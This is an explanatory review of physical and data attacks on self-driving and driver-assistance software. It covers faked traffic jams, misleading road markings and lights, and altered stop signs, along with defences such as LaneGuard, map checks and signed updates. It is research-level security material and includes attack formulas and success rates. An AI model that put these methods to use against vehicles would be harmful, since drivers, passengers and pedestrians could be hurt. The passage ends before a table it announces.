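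In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert showed that real phones can create a false jam too. He pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and the streets he walked turned red on Google Maps. Ahlert's *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), which accompanies the work, argues that Google's maps make virtual changes to the real city. Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps* reports that Weckert spent an hour or two at each spot. He believed this was long enough to change the traffic but called that a "subjective feeling", and there seem to be no measurements of how many drivers turned away. Benson's *Google is mulling what to do* reports Google's reply that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but had not quite worked out how to detect travel by wagon.

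Weckert's phones would have passed the Wi-Fi test because they were on the street. Google's error was to assume that a slow phone meant a slow car. Proving that a device is genuine and in the right place therefore does not show what is happening on the road.

A falsely reported traffic jam might delay one self-driving taxi by only a few minutes, but a whole fleet using the same traffic feed could take the same detour at once. Weckert noted that diverted cars can cause a real jam elsewhere.

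### A public map as a check on the camera

The Irvine team's program, LaneGuard, is meant for ordinary level 2 cars that use a camera to stay in their lane. It needs only a satellite receiver of the kind found in a phone and a map such as OpenStreetMap or Google Maps. These maps show where a road goes but not its separate lanes, so LaneGuard compares shapes. It shifts the map's route sideways until it runs through the car's position, then measures the area between that route and the lane centre detected by the camera software:

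δ = ∫₀ᴰ |shifted route(x) − lane centre(x)| dx, with D = 20 metres.

A large area means that the detected lane bends away from the road.

Takami Sato and colleagues tested this on 40 recorded drives, half on highways and half on local roads. For each drive, they simulated one attack to the left and one to the right, using a road patch that looks like dirt but misleads lane detection. LaneGuard caught 89 per cent of the 80 attacks with either map. The average area was about 30 square metres on unaltered roads and 140 under attack, equivalent to average gaps of 1.5 and 7 metres. The team set the alarm threshold at about 90 square metres because that value worked best on those same 80 attacks, so the detection rate might be lower on new ones.

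LaneGuard's main weakness is false alarms. On 11,558 ordinary five-second drives, it raised the alarm in 12 per cent of the camera frames it checked. Sometimes the car was pointing slightly to one side, or LaneGuard had matched it to the wrong point on the map, so that the route began to curve while the road was still straight. Combining several frames did not help.

The team also tested LaneGuard on a real highway, adding a simulated attack to the live camera data. LaneGuard raised no false alarms and missed the attack in four frames, each lasting a twentieth of a second. But the route was 2 kilometres long, so one pass at about 120 kilometres per hour took about a minute.

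A map this coarse can expose only large errors. If a false line moved the detected lane centre sideways by 1.1 metres, the largest shift that the Waseda team measured in a completed drive, the area over 20 metres would be 22 square metres, less than LaneGuard's average on an unaltered road. Takami Sato and colleagues also accept that an attacker might keep the difference below the threshold by moving the car gradually, though this would give a human driver more time to react. The extra time would not help in a driverless taxi, which has nobody at the wheel. An HD map would allow a much finer comparison, but only if the car knows its own position precisely, which usually takes lidar.

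Maps can also make the prediction stage harder to mislead. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested prediction software by slightly altering its input, the recorded tracks of nearby cars. Adding a map to one program reduced its average error by 22 per cent on the original tracks and by 31 per cent on the altered ones. The map does not change when someone falsifies a track, so a program that uses both relies less on the track. But *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes attacks that alter the map input to such programs instead.

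A car can also use its camera to correct its estimated position on the map. Shen, Luo and colleagues used live lane detection to expose false satellite positions, and report that on recorded drives they caught every attack without a false alarm.

### When the map and the sensors disagree

An example with invented figures shows what comparing the live reading with the stored map can achieve. Suppose that at a given place the live reading of the lanes has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the stored map has a 2% chance. Suppose also that the two errors are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

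| | Live reading true | Live reading false |
|---|---|---|
| **Map true** | 0.882 | 0.098 |
| **Map false** | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The map and the sensors are both wrong in 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 of cases, and exactly one is wrong in 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116. A car that proceeds only when the two agree would follow a false lane at no more than 2 places in a thousand, and fewer in practice, because two false readings must also match each other. A car relying on the map alone would do so at 20 places in a thousand, and one relying on the sensors alone at 100. But the car that requires agreement would also halt at about one place in nine, and halting can be dangerous too.

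Always trusting one source over the other would avoid the halts but lose the benefit of comparing them. A car that always follows the map, for example, goes wrong whenever the map is wrong. To benefit from the comparison, the car needs another way to respond to a difference, such as slowing down to look again or consulting another source. If it adds a third independent source that is false with probability 0.05 and follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two of the three are false, which happens in about 0.008 of cases. That is a lower error rate than any one source has alone, and the car never has to halt.

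An attacker can use the agreement rule against the car. If someone paints a line that always misleads the sensors, the car is misdirected in 2 per cent of cases and halts in the other 98 per cent. Wang and colleagues saw the same problem in Waze, which attackers could disable by sending inconsistent data if the service ignored all inconsistent reports.

This example assumes that the two errors are independent. The chance that the live reading and the map are both false is 0.10 multiplied by the chance that the map is false given that the live reading is false. That second number is 0.02 only if the errors are independent. If a mapping car has already driven past the false line, the map may contain it too.

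Suppose the map has copied the false line at half the places where the live reading is false, and keeps its 0.02 error rate at the other half. The map and the live reading are then both false in 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.051 of cases, about 25 times as often as before. If the map has copied every false line, both are false in 0.10 of cases, and comparing them no longer protects the car against false readings. The share of places where the car halts falls from 0.116 with no copying to 0.067 when half the false lines are copied and 0.018 when all are, so an operator who judged the check by how rarely the cars stopped would think it was improving.

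More mapping cars do not solve this, because fifty cars that pass the same false line will send fifty matching, wrong reports. The Wi-Fi test for fake phones would not help either, since every car is genuine. A mapping service could wait for observations from different days, or compare a new lane with the road authority's record of planned works. Either step would also delay updates about real changes, just when cars most need them.

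The map and the sensors can also be wrong at the same time without an attacker, especially around road works, where both are least reliable. The attacks on live maps in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* would also be more dangerous there.

### What a signed update can prove

Miyu Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures for map updates. The supplier uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, and the car checks that code with a matching public key. The check detects changes made by an attacker who can reach the network or a distribution server but does not have the key. It protects much less against changes that enter the map by other routes.

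| Route | What a signature does | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the file after signing | Exposes it | Nothing else needed if the key is safe |
| False entry made inside a supplier | Nothing, if the supplier then signs the file | Comparison with an older map or with the sensors |
| False reports from cars | Can show which car sent a report, if cars sign them | Reports from unrelated cars |
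| False markings recorded by honest cars | Nothing | Later surveys, records of road works |
| Edits to a public map | Nothing, if the edit comes before signing | Review by other editors |

An old map file's signature remains valid, so the car also needs a version number or expiry date to avoid accepting the file as new.

False data can come from a genuine source, as it has with Google Maps. On 10 March 2026 the app showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed for more than half a day. Many drivers left the motorway, which disrupted the city's rush-hour traffic. In *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the City of Wiesbaden complained that Google should have corrected the error within minutes. A similar error in 2025 affected motorways across Germany during a public holiday, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country*. In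 October 2026 the app showed non-existent accidents around Chicago, some for about 17 hours, according to Fakti's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents*. Signing the data would not have exposed these errors, because the data came from Google.

Catching errors like these requires checking the map's content. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) describes software that tests a new HD map against rules for road design and automated driving, without a second map for comparison. The team ran it on maps generated from real data and on maps with deliberately added defects, then compared the reported violations with the raw data by hand. They present this as a feasibility study, not a full benchmark.

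Rules of this kind can catch a lane that ends in a wall or suddenly doubles in width. They would be less likely to catch the smallest change in the Waseda study, because 3.5 metres is an ordinary lane width. A program might notice if the wider lane overlapped its neighbour, but an attacker could move the neighbour's edge as well. The map would then be consistent and correctly signed, but a car like the one in the simulation could still end up 60 centimetres from where it should be.

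## Can changed lane markings and road edges steer a car off course?

A car without a stored map follows the lanes that its software detects in camera images, and a car with a stored map needs the same detection to notice errors in that map. In 2019, researchers at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by putting three small stickers on the road. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers used lights and printed boards at the roadside and chalk on the asphalt to mislead more complex software that builds maps as the car drives. They measured large errors in the maps and in the paths that a planning program computed from them. But no real car steered by a false map in any of the three studies, so nobody has yet shown that such a map would send a current driverless car off course.

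### From camera images to a planned path

Many lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars rely on lane detection. Software finds the lane markings in the front camera's image, and the car steers toward the middle of the lane. If the software detects a left bend where the road is straight, the car turns left.

A live map takes more work, because the software has to combine pictures from cameras all round the car into one view from above. As a formula,

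M(I₁, …, I_K) = {V₁, …, V_N},

where I₁ to I_K are the camera images and each V is one map element, such as a road edge, stored as an ordered list of points (typically 20) that form a line or an outline. MapTR, a widely used research model that all three recent studies attacked, maps an area 30 metres wide and 60 metres long around the car. It works out each line partly from the images and partly from the other lines nearby. That can help when a parked van hides a stretch of kerb, because the opposite kerb usually runs parallel to it.

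The planning stage then searches the map for a path. The planner in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the map into 25-centimetre squares and looks for the route with the lowest total penalty. An empty square adds 1, a square on a lane divider 50, and a square on a road edge 200. Ignoring the extra penalty for turning, this planner would go about 50 metres out of its way to avoid crossing a road edge one square thick. If the edge is missing from the live map, the same crossing adds only 1, and the path can run straight over a real kerb. If the live map has a false edge across the lane, the planner makes the car swerve or stop.

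### Stickers and dirt on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla Model S with software from 2018 for *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line by blurring it with patches, but judged this impractical. Technology Times quotes them as saying that unobtrusive markings could hardly disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla.

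Adding a false lane was easier. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggests why: Tesla had presumably trained the software on many broken and covered lines, so it could follow a lane with little paint left. That ability seems to have made it too likely to treat a few marks as a lane. With three stickers on the road, the car moved into the oncoming lane. A later study of Tesla's lane detection, partly by the same lab, also blamed over-sensitivity to subtle stickers, according to slides from a course at KAIST, a South Korean university.

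Tesla said no customer had ever encountered the problem in real driving, according to Business Insider. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reports that experts considered the test outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so a driver should have been ready to take the wheel. According to the abstract Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the lab had full control of the car's Autopilot computer while it studied the software. Without that control, an outsider would find it harder to work out where to put the stickers, though placing them requires no access to the car.

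In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and colleagues used printed patches on the road surface instead. The patches carry a pattern computed to mislead lane centring, the function that holds a car in the middle of its lane. Sato and colleagues used a similar dirt-like patch in their later LaneGuard tests, which measured the error in the detected lane, not how far a car would have moved.

Stickers and patches have to be placed on the road surface, where road crews can find and remove them. The attacks on live maps mostly work from the roadside.

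### A bias towards symmetrical roads

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, by Yang Lou and colleagues, starts with an error that occurs even without an attack. Models that build live maps tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images, which is correct for a straight road or an ordinary crossroads. But at a fork, a merge or the entrance to a car park, one side bends away while the other continues, and the models often draw both as straight.

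To measure this, the team took 100 symmetrical and 100 asymmetrical scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It sorted the scenes by the curvature of the two road edges. For an edge with coordinates x and y, the curvature at each point is

k = |x′y″ − y′x″| / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2).

A scene counted as asymmetrical if the left and right curvatures differed by more than 0.3 at some point while one side stayed nearly straight. An AI model that reads images and text then removed wrongly sorted scenes. When the scenes were unaltered, MapTR drew about a third of the asymmetrical ones as symmetrical, and an older model, VectorMapNet, did so in 60 out of 100. MapTR drew 19 of the symmetrical scenes as asymmetrical, and VectorMapNet drew 7 that way.

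Lou and colleagues give three causes. Fewer than a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetrical. The models use neighbouring lines to work out each line's shape, which causes errors when a neighbour is straight and the real edge is not. Nothing constrains the 20 points that make up each line, so a curve easily turns into a straight line. They also estimated MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. The average uncertainty was 0.178 when the model wrongly drew a symmetrical road and 0.464 when it drew an asymmetrical one. Because MapTR was more confident in these errors than in its drawings of asymmetrical roads, a car could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

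An attacker can cause the error by disrupting the camera's view of the bend. The team used either a bright torch that dazzles the cameras or a board with a computed pattern. "Road straightening" hides a turn, so the car has no path into it. This can be dangerous at a merge, where it can hide the lane from which fast traffic is joining. An "early turn" moves the bend on the live map closer to the car, so the planned path may cut across the real kerb.

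The attack sometimes failed because the model could still detect the turn from another visible edge. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) therefore added a second light to disrupt the model's view of that edge too. Two bright torches would be conspicuous, so they used near-infrared light, which people barely see but many camera sensors record.

Both teams digitally added the lights to the same 100 asymmetrical nuScenes scenes, then ran a standard path-search program on the resulting maps. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the program found no path to at least one destination ("turn lost") and the percentage in which a planned path crossed the real road edge ("edge crossed").

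| Map model | Turn lost: no attack | One light | Two infrared lights | Edge crossed: no attack | One light | Two infrared lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR, cameras | 27 | 44 | 55 | 10 | 27 | 30 |
| MGMap, cameras | 26 | 40 | 51 | 13 | 26 | 32 |
| DAMap, cameras | 26 | 41 | 53 | 14 | 25 | 33 |
| GeMap, cameras | 19 | 36 | not tested | 10 | 26 | not tested |
| GeMap, cameras and lidar | 15 | 27 | not tested | 10 | 18 | not tested |

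The printed board raised MapTR's rate of lost turns to 44 per cent and its rate of crossed edges to 21 per cent. Adding a third, fourth and fifth infrared light had little further effect.

Only part of this comes from the symmetry bias. For comparison, Lou and colleagues tried random positions for the torch and kept the best one in each scene. This raised the share of crossed edges from 10 to 22 per cent, and their method, which targets the bias, added only 5 points more. The bias mattered more for lost turns, where the random search reached 34 per cent and their method 44.

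An attacker needs a complete copy of the model to design the board, but for the lights only needs to run the model and see its output. When the team used settings computed for MapTR against VectorMapNet, lost turns rose from 58 to as much as 73 per cent, but crossed edges did not increase. An attacker without access to a company's software might therefore be able to hide a turn, but would be less likely to send the car over a kerb.

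### Searching for natural-looking changes

A dazzling light or a patterned board at least looks odd. Wang and colleagues instead searched for changes that could pass for shadows, damp or stained asphalt. Their program, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures in small steps. MIRAGE converts the car's camera pictures into a compact code z, alters the code slightly, adds some noise, and has the diffusion model redraw the scene with the true road layout held fixed. It repeats this 30 times, looking for the alteration δ that minimises

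L_map(M(G(z + δ))) + λ · L_text(G(z + δ)), with every entry of δ between −0.5 and 0.5.

Here G turns the code back into pictures and M draws the live map from them. L_map is low when the map contains the error the attacker wants. L_text is low when the change fits a phrase such as "a wet road surface", and λ sets the weight given to L_text.

The team tested MIRAGE against MapTR on 100 random nuScenes scenes for each kind of error. In the removal tests, MIRAGE cut the average number of road edges detected from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, while the team's own copy of the roadside board removed only about a fifth of the edges. In the tests for invented edges, MIRAGE added an average of 1.88 per scene and the board added none. Asking for shadows or a wet road made little difference to removal and slightly increased the number of invented edges.

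Removing edges led the planner across a road edge in 52 per cent of scenes. In 33 per cent, it stopped more than 5 metres short of its goal or moved more than 3.5 metres sideways from its original path. Adding false edges caused the same share of false stops and detours, but only 15 per cent of paths crossed an edge. Wang and colleagues also report that MIRAGE corrupted 96 per cent of planned paths, but this figure counts any increase in a path's penalty score, however small, and the much weaker board reached 95 per cent on the same measure.

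It is less clear whether someone could reproduce these scenes on a street. MIRAGE alters each camera's picture separately, without requiring a shadow in the front view to match the one in the side view, so some of the scenes may not correspond to any possible road surface. Two AI models, but no people, rated the pictures for realism. The models judged 80 and 84 per cent of the altered pictures realistic, compared with 97 and 99 per cent of the originals.

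### Tests with real vehicles

Lou and colleagues drove a car with six cameras to eight forks, splits and merges on closed roads in an industrial park. They photographed each scene with and without interference and ran MapTR on the pictures. Without interference, MapTR drew one of the eight turns as straight. It drew all eight as straight with the torch and seven with the board. Early turns were harder to cause, and the torch succeeded in three scenes and the board in two. In a few more tests at night, the board failed because the cameras could barely see it, but the torch still hid the turn.

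Hu and colleagues kept their vehicle stationary in a closed field. Their infrared lights produced both kinds of error in the map, but the researchers do not say how many attempts they made or how many worked. The cameras had no infrared-blocking filter, so the result may not apply to cars that have one.

Wang and colleagues tested MIRAGE on an empty university road. They chalked rough outlines of its patterns on the road and filmed it with a separate camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3. They did not use the Tesla's own software. The chalk meant to remove edges made MapTR miss the central lane divider, though it still detected both road edges. The chalk meant to add edges made MapTR detect a pedestrian crossing that did not exist and a fragment of false edge. The team calls this a proof of concept. It did not test random chalk marks for comparison, so chalk of any shape may cause some of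 the effect.

All three studies tested the map but not the car's driving. At 50 kilometres per hour, a camera that records ten frames a second takes one every 1.4 metres, so software that combines several frames may correct an error before the car has moved far. Hu and colleagues ran MapTR on one frame at a time. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their attack weakens once the car has passed the light or board.

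Tests on VAD, an end-to-end driving model that plans from camera images and combines several frames, give mixed evidence. Lou and colleagues found that VAD's average path error over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 to as much as 3.71 metres, an increase of about a lane's width. Wang and colleagues gave VAD images they had computed for MapTR, and its path moved by only about half a metre. They suggest that using several frames gave VAD some protection. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Lou and colleagues used only asymmetrical scenes and seem to have aimed the attack at VAD itself.

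Of these tests, only the one by Tencent's lab moved a production car into the wrong lane, and it used software that is now eight years old.

### Defences for live maps

If the bias comes partly from a shortage of forks in the training data, training on more forks should reduce it. Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetrical scenes. Under the torch attack, the share of lost turns fell from 44 to 33 per cent, still above the original model's 27 per cent with no attack. With the board, the share fell only to 41 per cent. Crossed edges fell by 5 percentage points with the torch and rose by 1 with the board. Retraining is still worth doing because it also made the map more accurate on unaltered roads.

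Filtering the camera images works well against some attacks. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, which erases fine specks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised the number of detected edges under the board attack from 6.58 to 7.93, close to the normal 8.14. Against MIRAGE it raised the number only from 3.44 to 5.12, because its shadows have no fine specks to erase. Compressing the images helped less. Redrawing them with a diffusion model removed about three quarters of the false edges MIRAGE had created, but restored only a third of the real ones it had hidden. An attacker who knew about a filter might design a board that still works after filtering.

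In tests by Lou and colleagues, adding lidar weakened the attacks but didn't stop them, even though light and printed patterns disturb only the cameras. The model that combined camera and lidar data apparently still depended on the cameras to recognise road edges. Hu and colleagues tested no defences. An infrared-blocking filter on the lens is the obvious one to try, though it would make the cameras see less well at night if they need infrared.

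Other proposals would check the map before the car acts on it. *Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, argues that the prediction and planning stages do not check the output of perception. It proposes a detector for inconsistencies between frames, though for tracked objects, not road edges. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether shadows fit the sun's position and comparing the live map with lidar or radar data, but they tested neither.

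### The same errors without an attacker

Shadows, glare and blocked views can cause the same kinds of error by accident. In one test by Lou and colleagues, a passing vehicle hid the start of a turn, and that alone made MapTR draw the road as straight. Wang and colleagues recorded about 20 minutes of ordinary driving and found undetected edges near strong shadows and false ones on unusual surfaces. They picked these frames by hand, so the recording does not show how often such errors happen.

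Wang and colleagues ran MapTR on 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples and found at least one missing edge or divider in 97.5 per cent of them. Most of the gaps were too small to affect the planner. They then picked 150 of the worst samples, in three groups of 50. In two of the groups, 24 and 28 per cent of planned paths went off the road, and the rate was lower in the third. The two higher rates were about half the rate that MIRAGE achieved by removing edges from random scenes.

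Forks and other asymmetrical scenes made up 407 of the 2,095 usable scenes in Lou and colleagues' test data. If the planner failed to reach a destination in 27 per cent of those, it failed in about one in 20 of all usable scenes without any interference, not counting any failures on symmetrical roads. No taxi service could run on software that failed so often, so the percentages in these studies are a poor guide to how often a commercial car would fail. But commercial software has also gone wrong at forks. In the 2018 Mountain View crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier between diverging lanes.

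None of the live-map studies tested worn paint. The closest evidence comes from road authorities' work on lane-keeping systems. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, found in *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* that contrast between the marking and the road surface is critical for lane detection. Faded paint on pale concrete should therefore be harder to detect. But Austroads' *Connected and Automated Vehicles* notes that automated steering also uses kerbs and road shoulders, which may help where the paint has gone. In the United States, *pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025), from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), found too little research on how contrast markings and the width and spacing of broken lines affect automated driving. It also reports its own trials in Minnesota and Texas, by day and at night.

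### What this means for cars without a stored map

The planners in these studies relied only on the live map, so the results are most relevant to cars without an HD map, though commercial cars have other checks that the researchers could not test. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Tesla's or Wayve's software has the same bias towards symmetrical roads. There is reason to suspect it does, because most roads are symmetrical and any fleet will record far more straight road than forks. A company with millions of recorded drives can correct for this by picking out the forks, much as Lou and colleagues did.

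Even a "mapless" car carries a navigation map, which can expose some of these errors. If the route turns right in 30 metres but the live map shows no turn, something is wrong. The car could slow down and look again, or drive on and take another route. A navigation map is too coarse to reveal that the live map has misplaced a bend by a metre or two, but an HD map could.

How well a stored map exposes a false edge also depends on how long the interference lasts. Lou and colleagues point out that an attacker could switch on a light only when the target car approaches. A mapping car that passed an hour earlier would have recorded the true road, so the stored map could still reveal the false edge. Paint or stickers that stay on the road for weeks are more likely to be recorded in the map too.

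## Do altered signs defeat a whole vehicle or only its sign reader?

A car has to read a traffic sign only once, in time to act on it, whereas a false lane line has to mislead the software for as long as the car follows it. In cars that store the signs they have read, a real sign is therefore hard to hide and a fake one is easier to pass off as real. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine tried twelve altered signs on production cars. Only two worked, both on the stop-sign reader of a single model. The researchers checked what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it stopped.

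### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned model gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise it. Suppose a detector gives a photograph x of a stop sign a score S, which is high when the model is confident that it has found one. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change the pixels that matter most. On a real street the result has to work from many distances and angles, so the calculation looks for a pattern δ that minimises

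average over views v of S(v(x + m·δ)).

Each v imitates a different distance, angle or light, and the mask m limits the change to the area that the stickers will cover.

Eykholt and colleagues used this approach in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) to make stickers and posters that hid a stop sign from a detector. They could also make the detector find a sign where there was none. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the original success rates for hiding a sign as 63.5 per cent against the detector that the pattern was made for and 18.9 per cent against other models. The second figure matters more for a street attack, because carmakers keep their software secret and an outsider has to design the stickers on a public model and hope that they also work on the car.

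A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader. The team altered speed limit signs in ways people would struggle to notice, without access to the sign reader's software. According to the paper, the signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions. This answered the objection that such attacks worked only on research models, but misreading a speed limit is still a failure of the sign reader alone.

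### Projected phantoms

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a paper on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), Nassi and colleagues projected "phantoms", pictures of people and traffic signs, onto roads and flat surfaces or showed them on digital billboards. Cars responded as if the people and signs were real. Shen and colleagues list this among the few studies that used a real vehicle controlling its own steering, throttle and brakes. The attack doesn't require altering a sign or computing a pattern. It also requires no knowledge of the car's software, because a detector trained to find stop signs will tend to detect a picture of one.

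Nassi and colleagues proposed a defence that checks whether a detected object fits its surroundings and reflects light as a real one would. According to Shen and colleagues, it adds almost no delay and was hard to bypass with existing adversarial attacks. Lidar should also help against a projected pedestrian, which has no depth. It would help less against a sign shown on a billboard, since a real sign is a flat board too.

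### Why a misread sign may not matter

Lu and three colleagues argued in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and that an altered sign misleads the software from only some of them. Two teams demonstrated physical attacks on detectors the following year, and by then three of the four sceptics had published a sign attack of their own. Attackers had overcome much of this limitation by averaging over many views when designing the alterations.

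A better argument for the sceptics is that fooling one component may not affect the rest of the car. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between the physical change and the model's input. An attacker can calculate the ideal pixel values but controls only paper, paint or light, and the printer, the weather and the camera all alter what reaches the model. The second is between an effect on one component and an effect on the whole system. They cite an estimate that a detector can miss an object in up to 98 per cent of cases without affecting object tracking.

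Few researchers had tested whether their attacks affected how the vehicle drove. In the 2022 review, 25.4 per cent of the works on attacks and defences measured any such effect. The share was 7.4 per cent for camera object detection, the field that includes most sign attacks. By comparison, every attack study in a similar review of drone security had tested the whole system.

Shen and colleagues then ran such a test, reproducing three ways of hiding a stop sign: Eykholt's method (RP2), ShapeShifter and SIB. In a simulator, a car approached the sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. The team used three versions of the driving software, which differed in whether they had a map and sensor fusion.

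All three attacks worked very well against the detector. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres, and the other two hid it in every frame of their best 50-frame run at 10 miles per hour. But RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 miles per hour. In the other cases, the tracking software had recorded the sign from an earlier frame and kept it in memory until the car stopped. When ShapeShifter succeeded, the car approached slowly enough that the tracker eventually deleted the sign.

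The distance at which a pattern works also matters. A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second), it needs about 21 metres if it brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, and about 8 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The pattern therefore has to keep the car from recognising the sign until it is within about 8 metres of the stop line to make it overrun the line.

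When Wang and colleagues reproduced the RP2 attack, it hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 24 per cent of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 10 per cent at 5 to 10 metres. A car that first detected the sign at 12 metres could still stop by braking firmly. The average across all distances, 57 per cent, is therefore a poor guide to whether the car would stop.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), also from Irvine, attributed these failures to attacks designed without regard for the vehicle's physical properties, such as its braking limits and sensor positions. Taking those properties into account raised the success rate by about 70 per cent, according to Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. The sceptics' evidence is therefore weaker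 against patterns designed around a particular car than against patterns designed only to beat a detector.

### Attacks that did change how a vehicle moved

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for studies that had crossed both gaps. They narrowed 9,748 search results from 2017 to January 2024 down to 21 papers, 18 on cars and three on drones. Thirteen papers covered attacks on perception, seven covered attacks on end-to-end models, and one covered an attack on the planning stage. The failures included collisions, sudden braking, leaving the road and ignoring a sign or traffic light.

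These papers show that altered surroundings can change how a whole vehicle drives, but not how often, because the team excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. Most of the tests also took place in simulators. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of perception attacks and also identified limited real-world testing as a gap.

Most of the 21 attacks required complete access to the model. Only four did not, and three of those changed the surroundings: dots on the road that imitated a lane marking, false lines painted at a turn, and the phantoms of Nassi and colleagues. About half the attacks targeted cars that relied on one kind of sensor, and the rest targeted cars that used sensor fusion. Nearly every attack on a car with sensor fusion required complete access to the model, so fusion seems to make attacks harder for an outsider.

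Some end-to-end models have no sign reader to mislead. In one study, a pattern on a roadside billboard changed the steering angle that a model computed from the camera image, and the car left the road or crashed. The error reached the steering without passing through any tracking software. Commercial end-to-end systems are far more elaborate, and Waymo's still produces a list of objects and checks each path before the car follows it. A car without such a check would get less protection from the second gap than the modular software that Shen and colleagues simulated.

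### Twelve altered signs and four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested four cars that people can buy. They do not say which, but the four were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, so one car read both.

The team used RP2, SIB and a third method, FTE, whose inventors had reported that it worked on an unnamed commercial car. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with help from their inventors. Because the cars' software was secret, the team designed each pattern on two public models instead. This gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25-mile-per-hour signs, and 30 combinations of sign and car. On an empty car park roof, on sunny afternoons, a driver approached each sign three times at 5 miles per hour from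 about 50 metres away. The attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly all three times. In the other two, it failed every time. Both failures involved stop signs and the same car, the one that read both kinds of sign. One of the two patterns that caused them was RP2, which had carried over to other models in only 18.9 per cent of its inventors' tests. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent, fooled none of the four cars. An attack's success on research models was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work on a particular car.

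The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Stored maps cannot explain the difference, because no map includes a sign that researchers put up temporarily on a roof. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

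The average understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car. Anyone who found out which model it was could reliably hide stop signs from it, at least in good light and at walking pace. The team told the manufacturers about its findings. The attack would matter most in a car that stops for signs by itself, but the tests did not measure automatic stopping.

### Why remembering signs favours the forger

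Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds and then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four models still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds in every trial. Ordinary tracking software usually drops a vanished object within about three seconds. These cars seemed to store the sign with its position and clear it only after passing that position.

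This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car's approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for it to read and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. To hide a real sign, it has to succeed in every stretch. To plant a fake one, it has to succeed only once:

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(fake sign accepted) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

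The car's approach to a sign is divided into m = d/(vt) stretches, where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. If an attack works half the time in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign in 3 per cent of approaches, because it must work in every stretch, but makes the car accept a fake one in 97 per cent, because it has to work only once.

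The team applied a version of these formulas to its own outdoor stop-sign measurements, which used research models. The table compares the share of frames in which each method hid the sign with the estimated chance of hiding it for a whole approach. The last two columns show averages over six models that the pattern was not designed for.

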